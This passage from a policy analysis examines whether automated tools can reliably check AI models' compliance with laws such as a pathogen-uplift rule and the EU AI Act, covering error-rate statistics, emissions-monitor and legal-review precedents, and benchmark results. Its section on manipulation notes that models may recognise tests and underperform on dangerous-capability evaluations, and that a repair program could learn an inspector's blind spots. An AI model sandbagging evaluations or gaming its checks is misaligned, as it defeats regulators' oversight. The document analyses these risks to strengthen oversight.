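This is a single case with a condition about standards, so it can't show whether an automatability trigger would work. It suggests, however, that legislators may dislike a conditional start date even when a deadline limits the uncertainty. O'Keefe and Frazier's sample would be harder to plan for, because it gives companies one month's notice, while the Commission offered at least six. The European delay arose because the institutions responsible for standards and supervision were behind schedule, and had little to do with the limits of technology. Whoever has to test and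 approve compliance tools could also fall behind.

### Legal credit for using an approved tool

O'Keefe and Frazier propose safe harbours, such as fewer inspections or a rebuttable presumption of compliance, and compare them with the AI Act, which lets companies rely on approved codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. The comparison is loose because a code describes what a company should do, while an automated compliance tool assesses whether the company or its model meets the rule.

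Besides honest use of the tool, they want regulators to be confident that using it properly leads to the intended safety results once the AI is deployed. They also want competition among vendors to keep prices down, and suggest that regulators might set up an approval scheme only if several vendors qualify. But competition could lead companies to choose the most lenient tool. To prevent that, a regulator would have to test all the approved tools on the same models.

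Inspections are one of the few ways to discover that a tool has passed a model it should have stopped. A regulator that inspects the tool's users less often will find fewer of these mistakes and may conclude that the tool is working well. Inspecting a random sample of the models that passed would guard against this. A rebuttable presumption does not require fewer inspections, but to overturn it, the regulator needs a way to examine models without relying on the tool.

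O'Keefe and Frazier want governments and philanthropists to speed up the development of compliance tools. They suggest assembling data sets, promising in advance to buy tools that work, and giving developers of the tools early access to restricted AI systems. They also suggest favouring policies that are easier to automate. That could tempt lawmakers to prefer duties such as filing a report in a set format over duties that require someone to judge whether a company's risk plan is adequate.

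### Designs for automated compliance

Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that AI systems are becoming too complex for human experts to assess by hand, and change so often that an assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. They propose a pair of programs that run throughout a system's life. The Inspector checks whether the system complies with the law. If it finds a violation, the Mechanic tries to repair the system, and the Inspector checks it again. This repeats until the Inspector finds no violations.

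The Inspector would receive up-to-date information on everything relevant to the law, including the system's training data, accuracy, logs, human oversight and intended use. Much of this may come from outside suppliers, and checking their claims without direct access to their data or models is an unsolved problem. The Inspector's output has to be specific enough for the Mechanic to act on. If a training set contained too many errors, for instance, the Inspector would identify the data set and the provision of the AI Act that it violates. The Mechanic would then produce an altered system ready for release, perhaps by correcting the data and retraining the model.

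The cycle ends when the Inspector passes the system, even if the system still breaks the law. Suppose the Inspector wrongly passes 1% of defective systems and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it passes at least one of 20 failed repairs is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The risk is greater if the Mechanic learns which changes pass inspection. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector. That would provide an outside check, but the Mechanic could still find the Inspector's weak spots through repeated attempts.

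Marino and Lane have not built this system. To measure progress towards it, they propose a collection of complete AI systems, some compliant and some not, with violations labelled by human experts. Several of the proposed tests also need an Inspector and a Mechanic already known to be reliable, but existing checkers examine only parts of a system, such as its documents or its model. Marino and Lane acknowledge that some of the repair tools do not exist yet, and that the approach has a serious problem if compliance is often a matter of opinion.

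A more modest project has produced working software. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a file format that the US government's cloud security programme requires, by adding 16 properties for AI. These include the metric to calculate, the limit it must meet, the reason for that limit and the risk it addresses.

A compliance officer first writes the checks into a policy file. A developer then adds a few lines to the code that trains or runs the model. As the code runs, the software records the data, program libraries and hardware used, calculates each metric and compares it with the limit. Depending on the policy, a failed check stops the run, triggers a warning or is only logged. The output is a file of results that other software can read, with a list of problems to fix.

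Cilla Ugarte and colleagues first tried this on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 records. One check used the disparate impact ratio, which compares how often two groups receive a given outcome, where 1 means equally often. The ratio for age was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so the check failed. The developers then reweighted the data to reduce gender bias, and the final model, which was 79.5% accurate, passed its gender check. The age problem remained because the reweighting addressed only gender.

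The gender ratio before training is 0.818 in the main results, which passes the minimum of 0.80, but 0.787 in a breakdown by group, which would fail. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do not explain the difference. Detailed records make such a discrepancy easier to find, but someone still has to check them. People also have to choose the limits, and here the minimum for age was much lower than the one for gender.

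The second trial generated 37 results across patient groups, using a published model that marks out 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The trials show that the same software can run in quite different settings and produce correctly formatted files. But such files can still contain wrong figures, and the trials do not show that the software's verdicts match those of a competent assessor. The software covers duties that apply before a system goes on the market, and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues have not tested it on language models. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software.

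### Where the cost figures come from

Advocates of automation often cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. Marino and Lane repeat it as an upper limit. The estimate comes from a study for the European Commission by the research institute CEPS and two consultancies, based on the Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and only if the company meets none of the requirements already in its normal business. The study assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk.

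The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, dropped both conditions. Its press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller), gave a total that CEPS believes came from applying the 17% to all AI investment. If high-risk systems cost about as much as other systems, the study's 10% assumption reduces the average overhead to 1.7% and the total to about €3 billion, and existing good practice would reduce it further.

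The think tank also warned in its press release that a smaller firm with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000, a figure that Marino and Lane also repeat. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS suspects that the think tank added the €330,000 and the €71,400. A firm that already has such a system would not pay the full amount, and a firm that builds one would not need another for its next product.

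Compliance may still be expensive despite these corrections, and CEPS acknowledges that the true costs could be higher or lower than its estimates. Niestadt reports that the Commission's assessment of the original proposal put the maximum burden for companies at €10,000, and that the Commission has since said several of its estimates may be too low. None of these figures measures how much of the cost AI could remove. The possible savings may be fairly small for businesses in general. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation, although the share could be much higher for an AI developer.

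The most specific claim about savings has even weaker support. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues write that adopting regulatory technology cut compliance costs by 40% to 70%. Because the sentence follows their account of OSCAL in cloud security, a reader might assume that OSCAL produced the savings. They attribute the figure to Kshetri (2023), in *Regulatory Technology and Supervisory Technology*, but do not state which firms or rules it covers, what counts as a compliance cost or whether it includes the price of the technology. The figure cannot measure savings under the AI Act, which entered into force only in August 2024. A useful estimate would compare the full cost of meeting the same duty with and without a tool, including set-up, human review and correcting the tool's mistakes.

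## What must be shown before a regulator relies on a compliance tool

Before giving a tool's verdicts legal weight, a regulator has to know how often they are wrong, for which models, and whether companies can exploit the mistakes. The sample trigger for the pathogen law reduces most of this to two error limits of 1% each. A tool could meet both limits on a set of test models and still be unreliable, for example because it fails on models built in a new way.

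Institutions that lack such evidence tend to fall back on procedure. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examined the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI and found repeated calls for error rates and independent tests. Nobody had produced them, and the court system relied instead on training, checklists and human review. When it approves an AI product for its staff, it means that the product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by treating a vendor's account of its development process as proof that the tool works.

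The regulator needs evidence on seven points, each of which would require a different study: the tool's validity, its error rates, its resistance to manipulation, its performance on new kinds of model, its stability after updates, its usefulness to human reviewers, and its effect on safety compared with existing practice.

### Validity

The pathogen tool has to predict the result of an uplift trial from indirect evidence, such as the model's answers to virology questions. Researchers would check those predictions by running the tool and an uplift trial on the same models and comparing the results.

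The choice of models largely determines what this comparison can prove. If the study includes weak old models and the strongest new ones, almost any measure of general ability will seem to predict uplift, because the newer models are better at nearly everything. The regulator needs a tool that can tell apart models close to the 50% limit, so the study should include models of similar general ability that differ in how much they help with pathogens, such as versions of one model trained with and without virology papers.

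Researchers also have to test a version of each model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. The law governs the export of weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. If a tool passes a model because the model refuses to answer, the result depends on a safeguard that a user can remove.

Uplift trials need many volunteers. Suppose 20% of volunteers succeed at a laboratory task with only the internet, and a model right at the legal limit raises this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 290 volunteers in each group, or 580 to test one model. If only 5% succeed without the model and it raises this by the same proportion, to 7.5%, they need about 1,470 in each group.

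### Error rates and the base rate

Suppose companies submit 1,000 models to a tool that meets both 1% limits, and the law covers ten of them because they have the dangerous ability. On average the results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Not covered | 9.9 | 980.1 | 990 |

If 1% of models are dangerous and a tool misclassifies 1% of the dangerous models and 1% of the harmless ones, half of its flags will be false. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so 1% of the harmless models is as many as 99% of the dangerous ones. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, about 91% of the flags would be false.

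Whether this matters depends on what a flag does. If it leads to an expert examination, experts examine about 20 models instead of 1,000. If it blocks the export by itself, the regulator stops one harmless model for every dangerous one.

The base rate also makes overall accuracy a poor guide. A worthless tool that passed every model would be right 99% of the time here. A regulator should therefore ask a vendor for the two error rates separately, and for the numbers of covered and uncovered models used to measure them.

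### How many test cases a 1% limit requires

Measuring a tool's false negative rate requires running it on models already known to have the dangerous ability. If the tool misses a share *q* of such models, and the test cases are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that *q* is at most 1% therefore needs at least 299 test cases, even if the tool catches them all. With fewer, a tool that misses 1% of such models would have more than a 5% chance of a perfect score, since 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

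So the tool has to catch 299 out of 299. If it misses one, the regulator needs a larger test, and it must catch all but one of 473. Looser limits need far fewer cases:

| Misses in the test | Cases needed to show at most 1% missed | At most 5% missed | At most 10% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 | 61 |

The number of misses allowed has to be set before the test begins. A result does not establish 95% confidence if the vendor can keep adding cases until the total looks good, or reports only the best of several tests.

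A test with 299 cases can also fail good tools. A tool that misses 0.5% of dangerous models, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. A tool will pass reliably only if it is much better than the limit or the test is much larger than the minimum.

A regulator is unlikely to find 299 known dangerous models. Few organisations can spend more than $10 million training a model, and if about one such model in 100 has the ability, finding 299 that do would mean examining roughly 29,900. The models that developers put under heightened safeguards in 2025 don't fill the gap, because the developers could not rule out a dangerous ability but had not shown that the models had one. Showing that takes an uplift trial or something comparable, and 299 trials with 580 volunteers each would require about 173,000 people, or roughly half as many if the trials shared a comparison group.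 Researchers could train dangerous models on purpose, but they would have to pay for the training and protect the models from theft.

With only ten known cases, a perfect score shows only that the tool misses no more than about 26% of dangerous models. That might be enough for deciding which models experts should examine first, but it is far from enough for the trigger.

The ground truth also has to be more accurate than the tool. An uplift trial with an 80% chance of detecting a model at the legal limit will miss one such model in five. If the ground truth is wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect tool will appear to be wrong in 5% of cases, and testing more cases will not show that it meets a 1% error limit.

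A useful test of the false positive rate needs capable models that know a lot of biology but still fall short of the limit, and proving that a model falls short takes a trial too. Obviously harmless models are much easier to find, but they are small or old, and no sensible tool would flag them.

### Why related models count for less

The calculation assumes that each test case provides new information. This is often untrue of AI models, because developers make many variants by further training a single base model. A tool that misses a dangerous ability in the base model will probably miss it in the variants too.

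Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If *n* cases come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have correlation *r*, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

The correlation is 0 when the tool's result on one variant gives no information about the others, and 1 when the tool always catches either every variant in a group or none. For 300 dangerous models in 30 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55. As a rough guide, catching all 300 is then evidence that the tool's miss rate is at most about 5%, rather than the 1% that would apply if the results were uncorrelated.

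Adding variants to each group barely helps. At this correlation, 30 groups provide at most as much evidence as 60 independent cases, however many models each group contains. The regulator needs more groups, meaning models that different developers have built from different starting points, and these are more expensive than variants.

Nobody knows *r* in advance, and a perfect score leaves no misses from which to estimate it. The regulator has to assume a value, and should probably assume a high one for variants of the same base model.

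### Resistance to manipulation

An error rate is an average over a particular population of models. If a tool is tested on a random sample of last year's dangerous models, its error rate describes those models, whose developers had no reason to fool the tool. Once a pass has legal value, companies can change which models they submit.

Suppose the 1% of dangerous models that a tool misses all perform badly on questions worded like an exam. Companies discover this, and half of those with dangerous models train them to do the same. The tool now misses just over 50% of the dangerous models it is used to check. Neither the tool nor the original measurement was faulty, and the regulator could not have learned of this risk from a test on 30,000 random cases.

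Even without a trick, a company could get a dangerous model passed by repeating the evaluation, as in the example of the Mechanic's failed repairs. At the same 1% chance per attempt, 69 attempts would give it an even chance of a pass. At the trigger's maximum price of $10,000 per evaluation, those attempts would cost $690,000, which a company that has spent over $10 million on training can afford. Regulators could make this harder by having the tool's operator log every evaluation and report the failures along with the pass.

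The relevant study tests whether people can trick the tool into passing a dangerous model. Independent teams receive models known to be dangerous, the same access to the tool that a company would have, and a reward for getting a model passed. The organisers then check that each model that passed still has its dangerous ability, because a team that removed the ability has complied and hasn't tricked the tool. They should publish how many attempts each success took and what it cost. If no team succeeds in a month, the regulator learns only that those teams couldn't trick the tool in that time, which doesn't give an error rate.

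On safe harbours, O'Keefe and Frazier write that compliance tools "should ideally be robust" to companies' attempts to game them. If a tool's verdict protects a company from penalties, regulators must make robustness a condition of approval. The case is stronger because Bengio and colleagues found that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might underperform on a test for dangerous capabilities even if nobody at the company intended it to.

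### New kinds of model, and new versions of the tool

Performance on familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Williams gives the example of legal software whose results on clean text don't transfer to a 500-page scanned record. A pathogen tool tested on chatbots might similarly fail on a system that plans experiments and operates laboratory software.

To test for this, researchers should freeze the tool and run it on models released afterwards, especially from developers whose models its designers never used. They should report the results for each kind of model separately, because a good average can hide a complete failure on a new kind. They also need to test enough models of each kind, since catching 30 out of 30 shows only that the tool misses at most about 9.5% of that kind. Regulators could list the tested kinds in an approval and require a new test for any others.

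The tool will also change. Many compliance tools run on a commercial language model, and Williams notes that the performance of these models is often unstable even under the same version name. He cites a study by Liu and colleagues of AI systems that check legal citations, which found that the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily from one generation of models to the next. Even an unchanged tool can become wrong when a legislature amends the law.

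Running the full test after every update would be impractical, so a regulator could combine it with a smaller, more frequent test of 29 known cases. This is a reasonable check for serious deterioration because a tool whose miss rate has risen to 10% has less than a 5% chance of catching all of them. A tool still at 1% would also miss at least one case about a quarter of the time, so a single miss should lead to a larger test, not immediate withdrawal. The regulator has to keep the cases secret and replace them from time to time, or vendors will fit their tools to them.

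### Usefulness to human reviewers

The sample trigger requires a summary for human reviewers. This summary helps only if reviewers can use it to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Williams proposes measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A high acceptance rate alone may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient.

People find some mistakes much more easily than others. Williams distinguishes errors that appear in the output, such as an invented court case, from omissions, such as a binding precedent that the tool overlooked. A lawyer can look up the invented case but can find the missing precedent only by redoing the research. The pathogen tool has the same problem. When it flags a model, it might provide a transcript in which the model gives laboratory instructions, and a biologist can judge whether they would work.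 But the biologist has nothing to check if the tool wrongly passes a model because it failed to bring out the model's ability.

At the rates in the example of 1,000 models, reviewers who read the summary of every pass would find about one wrong pass in 9,800, and few people stay alert for something that rare. Reviewers could correct the false flags, which are half of all flags, but they could also clear models that are dangerous. If they wrongly clear one in ten of the dangerous models that the tool flags, the combined process misses 10.9% of dangerous models, compared with 1% for the tool alone.

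False alarms also wear reviewers down. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

A randomised experiment would show whether review helps. Researchers would give one group of reviewers the tool's verdicts and summaries and another group only the underlying material. The cases would include known wrong passes and known wrong failures. Researchers should include more wrong passes than would occur in practice, or there will be too few to measure how often reviewers catch them. They should then allow for real reviewers being less alert because they see wrong passes less often.

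### Effect on safety compared with existing practice

A tool can be worse than human experts at judging any one model and still make the public safer. Suppose experts catch 95% of the dangerous models they examine but have time for only one model in five, chosen at random. They would stop 19% of all dangerous models, while a tool that catches 80% and examines every model would stop 80%. If the experts can pick out the riskiest models first, the tool's advantage shrinks, and the experts could even stop more than the tool.

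The comparison can also go against the tool. Human examiners may notice problems they weren't asked to look for, and a company that replaces them with a pathogen tool loses those discoveries. A company might also take more risks because it passed the tool's check. A study of the tool alone would not measure either effect.

Catastrophes are too rare for a study to measure how many a tool prevents. Regulators could instead count serious incidents and dangerous models stopped before export, and measure how long companies take to fix faults. One good design would run the tool and the existing method on the same models for a year, with independent experts settling disagreements and checking a sample of the models that both methods passed. Another would introduce the tool in stages, with the order of companies chosen by lot, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison group. With few companies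 and few dangerous models, either study might detect only a large difference, but the first would make better use of the available cases because it tests both methods on every model.

### Emissions monitors under the Acid Rain Program

Regulators have demanded much of this evidence before. The US Acid Rain Program, created in 1990, caps the sulphur dioxide that power plants emit. Each plant needs one tradable allowance for every ton it emits. The plant's owner runs a continuous emissions monitor in the smokestack and saves money if it reads low. In January 1993, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a regulation, known as Part 75, that set the conditions for trusting these readings.

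A monitor must pass certification tests before EPA relies on it. According to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), technicians feed the monitor gases of known concentration, traceable to reference materials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also measure the gas in the stack by an official reference method while the monitor is running, and the two sets of readings must generally agree to within 10%. If EPA doesn't respond to a complete application within 120 days, a monitor that passed all the tests is considered certified. O'Keefe and Frazier's sample trigger has the opposite default, since the pathogen law does not take effect if the Secretary of Commerce makes no decision. EPA can approve monitors by default because the tests have objective pass marks.

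The checks continue after certification, with the cheaper ones done more often. The monitor must measure known gases correctly every day, and gases at three different concentrations every quarter. Technicians compare it with the reference method twice a year, or once a year if it comes within 7.5%. They must do this comparison while the plant burns a normal fuel at its normal load, which makes it harder for the plant to run unusually cleanly during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

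Changes to the equipment can end the certification. *Initial certification and recertification procedures*, in the eCFR (a continuously updated but unofficial online version of federal regulations), requires an owner who replaces the analyser or moves the sampling probe to repeat the tests. During the tests, nobody may adjust the monitor beyond its routine daily calibration. The owner can use the new readings provisionally in the meantime, but if the monitor fails the main accuracy test, those readings generally become invalid back to the start of the test period.

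Part 75 also makes ignorance expensive. Owners have to report emissions for every hour that a plant operates, so they must fill any gap with a substitute figure. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* set the standard figures for sulphur dioxide according to how often the monitor has been producing valid data:

| Hours with valid data | Figure for a missing hour |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after the gap. For gaps over 24 hours, the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if that is higher |
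| 90% to 95% | The same average. For gaps over 8 hours, the 95th percentile if that is higher |
| 80% to 90% | The highest reading in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | The maximum potential concentration |

A plant with an unreliable monitor therefore has to use more allowances, which gives its owner a reason to repair the monitor. The pathogen law could use the same principle. If a company had not tested its model, or had tested it with a tool that had lost its approval, the model would count as dangerous until the company showed otherwise.

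An owner who wants to use a new kind of monitor has to test it against a certified monitor of the old kind. eCFR's *Alternative Monitoring Systems* requires paired hourly readings from both for at least 90% of 720 operating hours, plus separate readings for any other fuel with a significantly different sulphur content. The new monitor must be about as precise as the certified one, have a correlation of at least 0.8 with it, and pass a test for bias. Readings from consecutive hours at one plant resemble each other, much as variants of one AI model do, and the regulation includes an optional correction for this. EPA reported in 2009 that it had received and approved relatively few such applications, partly because the requirements are rigorous and partly because owners had other options.

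All this takes a lot of upkeep. EPA even checks the ground truth. Its *Protocol Gas Verification Program and Minimum Competency Requirements for Air Emission Testing* (2011) amended its programme for verifying the calibration gases and its standards for the people who carry out the tests. More than three decades after the regulation appeared, EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) still has about 30 pages on relative accuracy alone.

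### Technology-assisted review in litigation

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and a large company may have millions to search. With technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those labels to classify the rest. Recall and precision describe the result. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the process finds, so it equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant.

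The main early evidence came from comparing technology-assisted review with manual review. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) analysed data from a 2009 exercise at TREC, a conference where research teams test search methods on shared collections. Two teams that used technology-assisted review did better than the conference's own assessors would have done by reading the whole collection. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, the two methods had similar recall, but technology-assisted review had much higher precision. The study showed that technology-assisted review can beat manual review, but it covered only two teams working on one collection and did not show that every product does.

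In February 2012, the magistrate judge Andrew Peck approved the method for "appropriate cases" in a suit by five women against the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary. He also told lawyers to design a suitable process with quality control testing (Peck 2012, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*). His opinion appears to be the first of its kind, according to the legal blog post *Magistrate Judge Peck Issues Written Opinion Addressing Computer-Assisted Review*. The plaintiffs objected to his orders, but a district judge upheld them that April (*District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*).

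In a passage that Grossman and Cormack reproduce in *Selected Court Citations*, Peck wrote that the chosen method should beat an alternative on both recall and precision, and that its cost should be in proportion to what the case is worth. He asked for a comparison between methods, not perfection or a fixed error limit.

In each lawsuit, lawyers can separately check the software by reading a random sample of the documents it discarded. Suppose the software selects 18,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others. Lawyers read 2,400 of the discarded documents and find that 12, or 0.5%, are relevant. Even this low rate implies that the software discarded about 4,500 relevant documents, so its recall is only about 80%. The check matters because the side that runs the software may prefer not to find damaging documents.

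This check is much weaker for AI models. If the tool in the example of 1,000 models is far worse than its vendor believes and misses five of the ten dangerous ones, those five will be among about 985 models that passed. A regulator that examines 50 of these at random has only a 23% chance of finding any of the five. To have a 95% chance, it would have to examine about 440, each by a method as demanding as an uplift trial. Random inspections of passed models are still worthwhile, partly because they deter cheating, but finding nothing in a few dozen provides little reassurance. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on models that other evidence suggests may be dangerous, while still choosing some at random so that companies can't predict who will escape inspection.

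### What made ground truth available, and whether AI has an equivalent

Emissions monitors measure a physical quantity with an agreed definition. A supplier can cheaply make a cylinder of gas with whatever concentration of sulphur dioxide the tester wants, and the gas can't behave differently because it is being tested. AI regulators can't order a model that raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen by exactly 50%. The closest equivalent is a model in which researchers have planted a known fault.

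Williams identifies three advantages of document review: the software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate, so measuring the software's rate shows whether it meets the standard. The pathogen tool lacks the second advantage and has the others only in part. It gives yes-or-no answers, but the population of models it classifies keeps changing. A 1% miss rate may also be the wrong standard when a single miss could be catastrophic, whereas a lawsuit can usually proceed without a few relevant documents.

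Other duties in AI regulation are much closer to document review. Experts can read a sample of technical documents and decide whether each contains the information a law requires. Accountants can check from invoices whether a company spent more than $10 million on computing. For these duties, a regulator could collect several hundred labelled cases at modest cost and hold a tool to a strict error limit. Questions of legal judgement, such as whether a system falls into a high-risk category or whether a risk plan is adequate, are somewhere in between. Experts can label those cases too, but Williams warns that the right answer in legal tasks is usually contested. If two qualified lawyers disagree about 10% of the cases, no test against their labels can establish that a tool is wrong only 1% of the time. The regulator would have to publish its own rulings on disputed cases before testing tools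 against them.

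## How well current AI Act compliance tools perform

Several studies have tested tools that read documents or answer legal questions about the EU's AI Act, and most judged the tools against lawyers' answers. The best tools nearly match the lawyers who graded them, but no study shows that any tool meets the 1% error limits in O'Keefe and Frazier's sample trigger, and most of the studies could not have shown this.

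### Reading technical documentation

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation, but companies rarely publish it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses invented documents. (The team includes Marino and Lane, who designed the Inspector and the Mechanic.) A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, generated descriptions of high-risk systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. It then generated plans for whether and how each system would violate one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of documentation for each plan, 120 in all, about 80 of which were meant to show a violation.

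Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts for probability of compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Three people scored each excerpt. Ten language models then did the same task with the same material, but only the people could consult other sources.

The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which shows how much two sets of ratings agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The version used here counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the table, a positive difference means the model was more lenient than the median of the three experts.

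| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average difference from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.150 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.492 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.108 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.192 |
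| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.258 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median expert on all but seven excerpts. o3 mini gave 54.2% of excerpts a higher score than the median expert did, and only 1.7% a lower one. A regulator should worry about leniency more than random error, because a lenient tool passes systems that should fail. Rank correlation can hide leniency. By that measure, GPT-4o looks slightly better than GPT-5, because it put the documents in roughly the right order, even though it scored them almost half a point too high. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on the other three measures.

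None of these figures is a false negative rate. To calculate one, a regulator would have to choose a pass mark and count the violations that the tool passed. Even if a tool caught all of the roughly 80 excerpts steered towards a violation, that would show only that it misses at most about 3.7% of such excerpts. The true limit would be higher, because one model wrote all the excerpts and they cover only eight uses.

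All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so later models may well do better. It is less clear whether good results on invented documents carry over to real ones. *Simplifying software compliance* used real open-source high-risk systems and found that AI tools only partly agreed with legal experts. One tool, DoXpert, correlated moderately with the experts' judgements, while ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 had important problems. These ChatGPT models are even older than the ten, so it is hard to tell whether the real documents or the weaker models caused the poorer result.

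Experts reviewed a checker more favourably in *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli, 2026), which tested it on cases such as medical diagnostics and facial recognition in shops. They thought it useful before an audit, but it was weaker on questions that were highly technical or involved several laws.

### Expert disagreement as a limit on accuracy

The three experts who rated each excerpt often disagreed. Marino and colleagues measured the experts' agreement at 0.651 using Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. They consider this moderate, but too low for strong conclusions. In the worst case, three experts rated the same account of a credit-scoring system's risk management 1, 5 and 5.

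Some of this disagreement is fixable. One marker tended to score well below the others and another well above, and leaving both out raises alpha to 0.786. Training the markers better might raise it by about as much. The rest probably comes from unsettled law. When the experts did the marking, no court had interpreted the Act and the technical standards were unfinished, so lawyers could reasonably differ on how much risk management is enough.

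The best model's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the model is better than a lawyer. The model's score is its agreement with the median of three experts, and a median smooths out each individual's quirks. A fair test would have a fourth lawyer mark the same excerpts and see whether the lawyer or the model came closer to the three experts.

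The 0.863 result shows that the model predicts the middle opinion of this group. This is useful, but the model's answers could still be legally wrong.

Suppose each question has a right answer, yes or no, and each expert finds it 85% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three experts will then be wrong in about 6% of cases. If a tool is graded against the majority's answers, a perfect tool will be marked wrong in those cases, and a tool that makes the same mistakes as the majority will appear perfect. A regulator would need nine experts for each case to get the majority's error rate below 1%. Even nine would not help if they all misread the law in the same way, or if the law had no settled answer.

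A language model can supply the labels instead, but the uncertainty remains even though the disagreement is no longer visible. For *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) drew flowcharts from the Act and had a model write 339 scenarios to fit four risk levels. They gave the scenarios to a tool that looks up relevant articles of the Act and passes them to a small language model. The tool recognised 89% of the prohibited systems and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of those with minimal risk, many of which it apparently labelled "limited risk".

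Davvetas and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly define the two lower categories, so some of these mistakes may be in the labels. They also acknowledge legal experts still need to validate the data. The high-risk figure is more worrying because the Act does define that category, and the tool still missed about one case in eight.

### Answering questions about the Act

The company regenold ran and paid for the most recent test of purpose-built products. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes this challenge, which used 110 open-ended questions about the Act, from the definition of "risk" to the duties of a contractor that adapts a vendor's AI system and runs it under its own brand. Each question had up to five criteria that a correct answer had to meet and, usually, a list of articles it should cite. The contestants saw three example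 questions but none of the 110.

Regenold invited about 50 companies, university laboratories and individuals, and five took part. Those who accepted may have been more confident than the rest, so the results could overstate how well tools on the market perform. For comparison, Virgolin and colleagues tested three general-purpose systems: OpenAI's gpt-5.5 with web search, gpt-5.5 with a basic tool that retrieves five passages of the Act, and an unnamed model with built-in search.

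In the easy mode, each system answered a single question. In the hard mode, the question followed a long prepared conversation. After the system answered, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations (invented claims) and asked again, and only the second answer counted.

The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures, including correctness, references, brevity, tone and speed, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. In the table, an answer is fully correct if it met every criterion. The overall scores are calculated from the published measures.

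| System | Overall, easy mode | Fully correct, easy mode | Fully correct, hard mode | Expected references found, easy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 92% | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Ansvar AI | 87% | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5.5 with retrieval | 84% | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search | 83% | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 76% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
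| Unnamed model with search | 71% | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous company | 65% | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Anonymous university laboratory | 61% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

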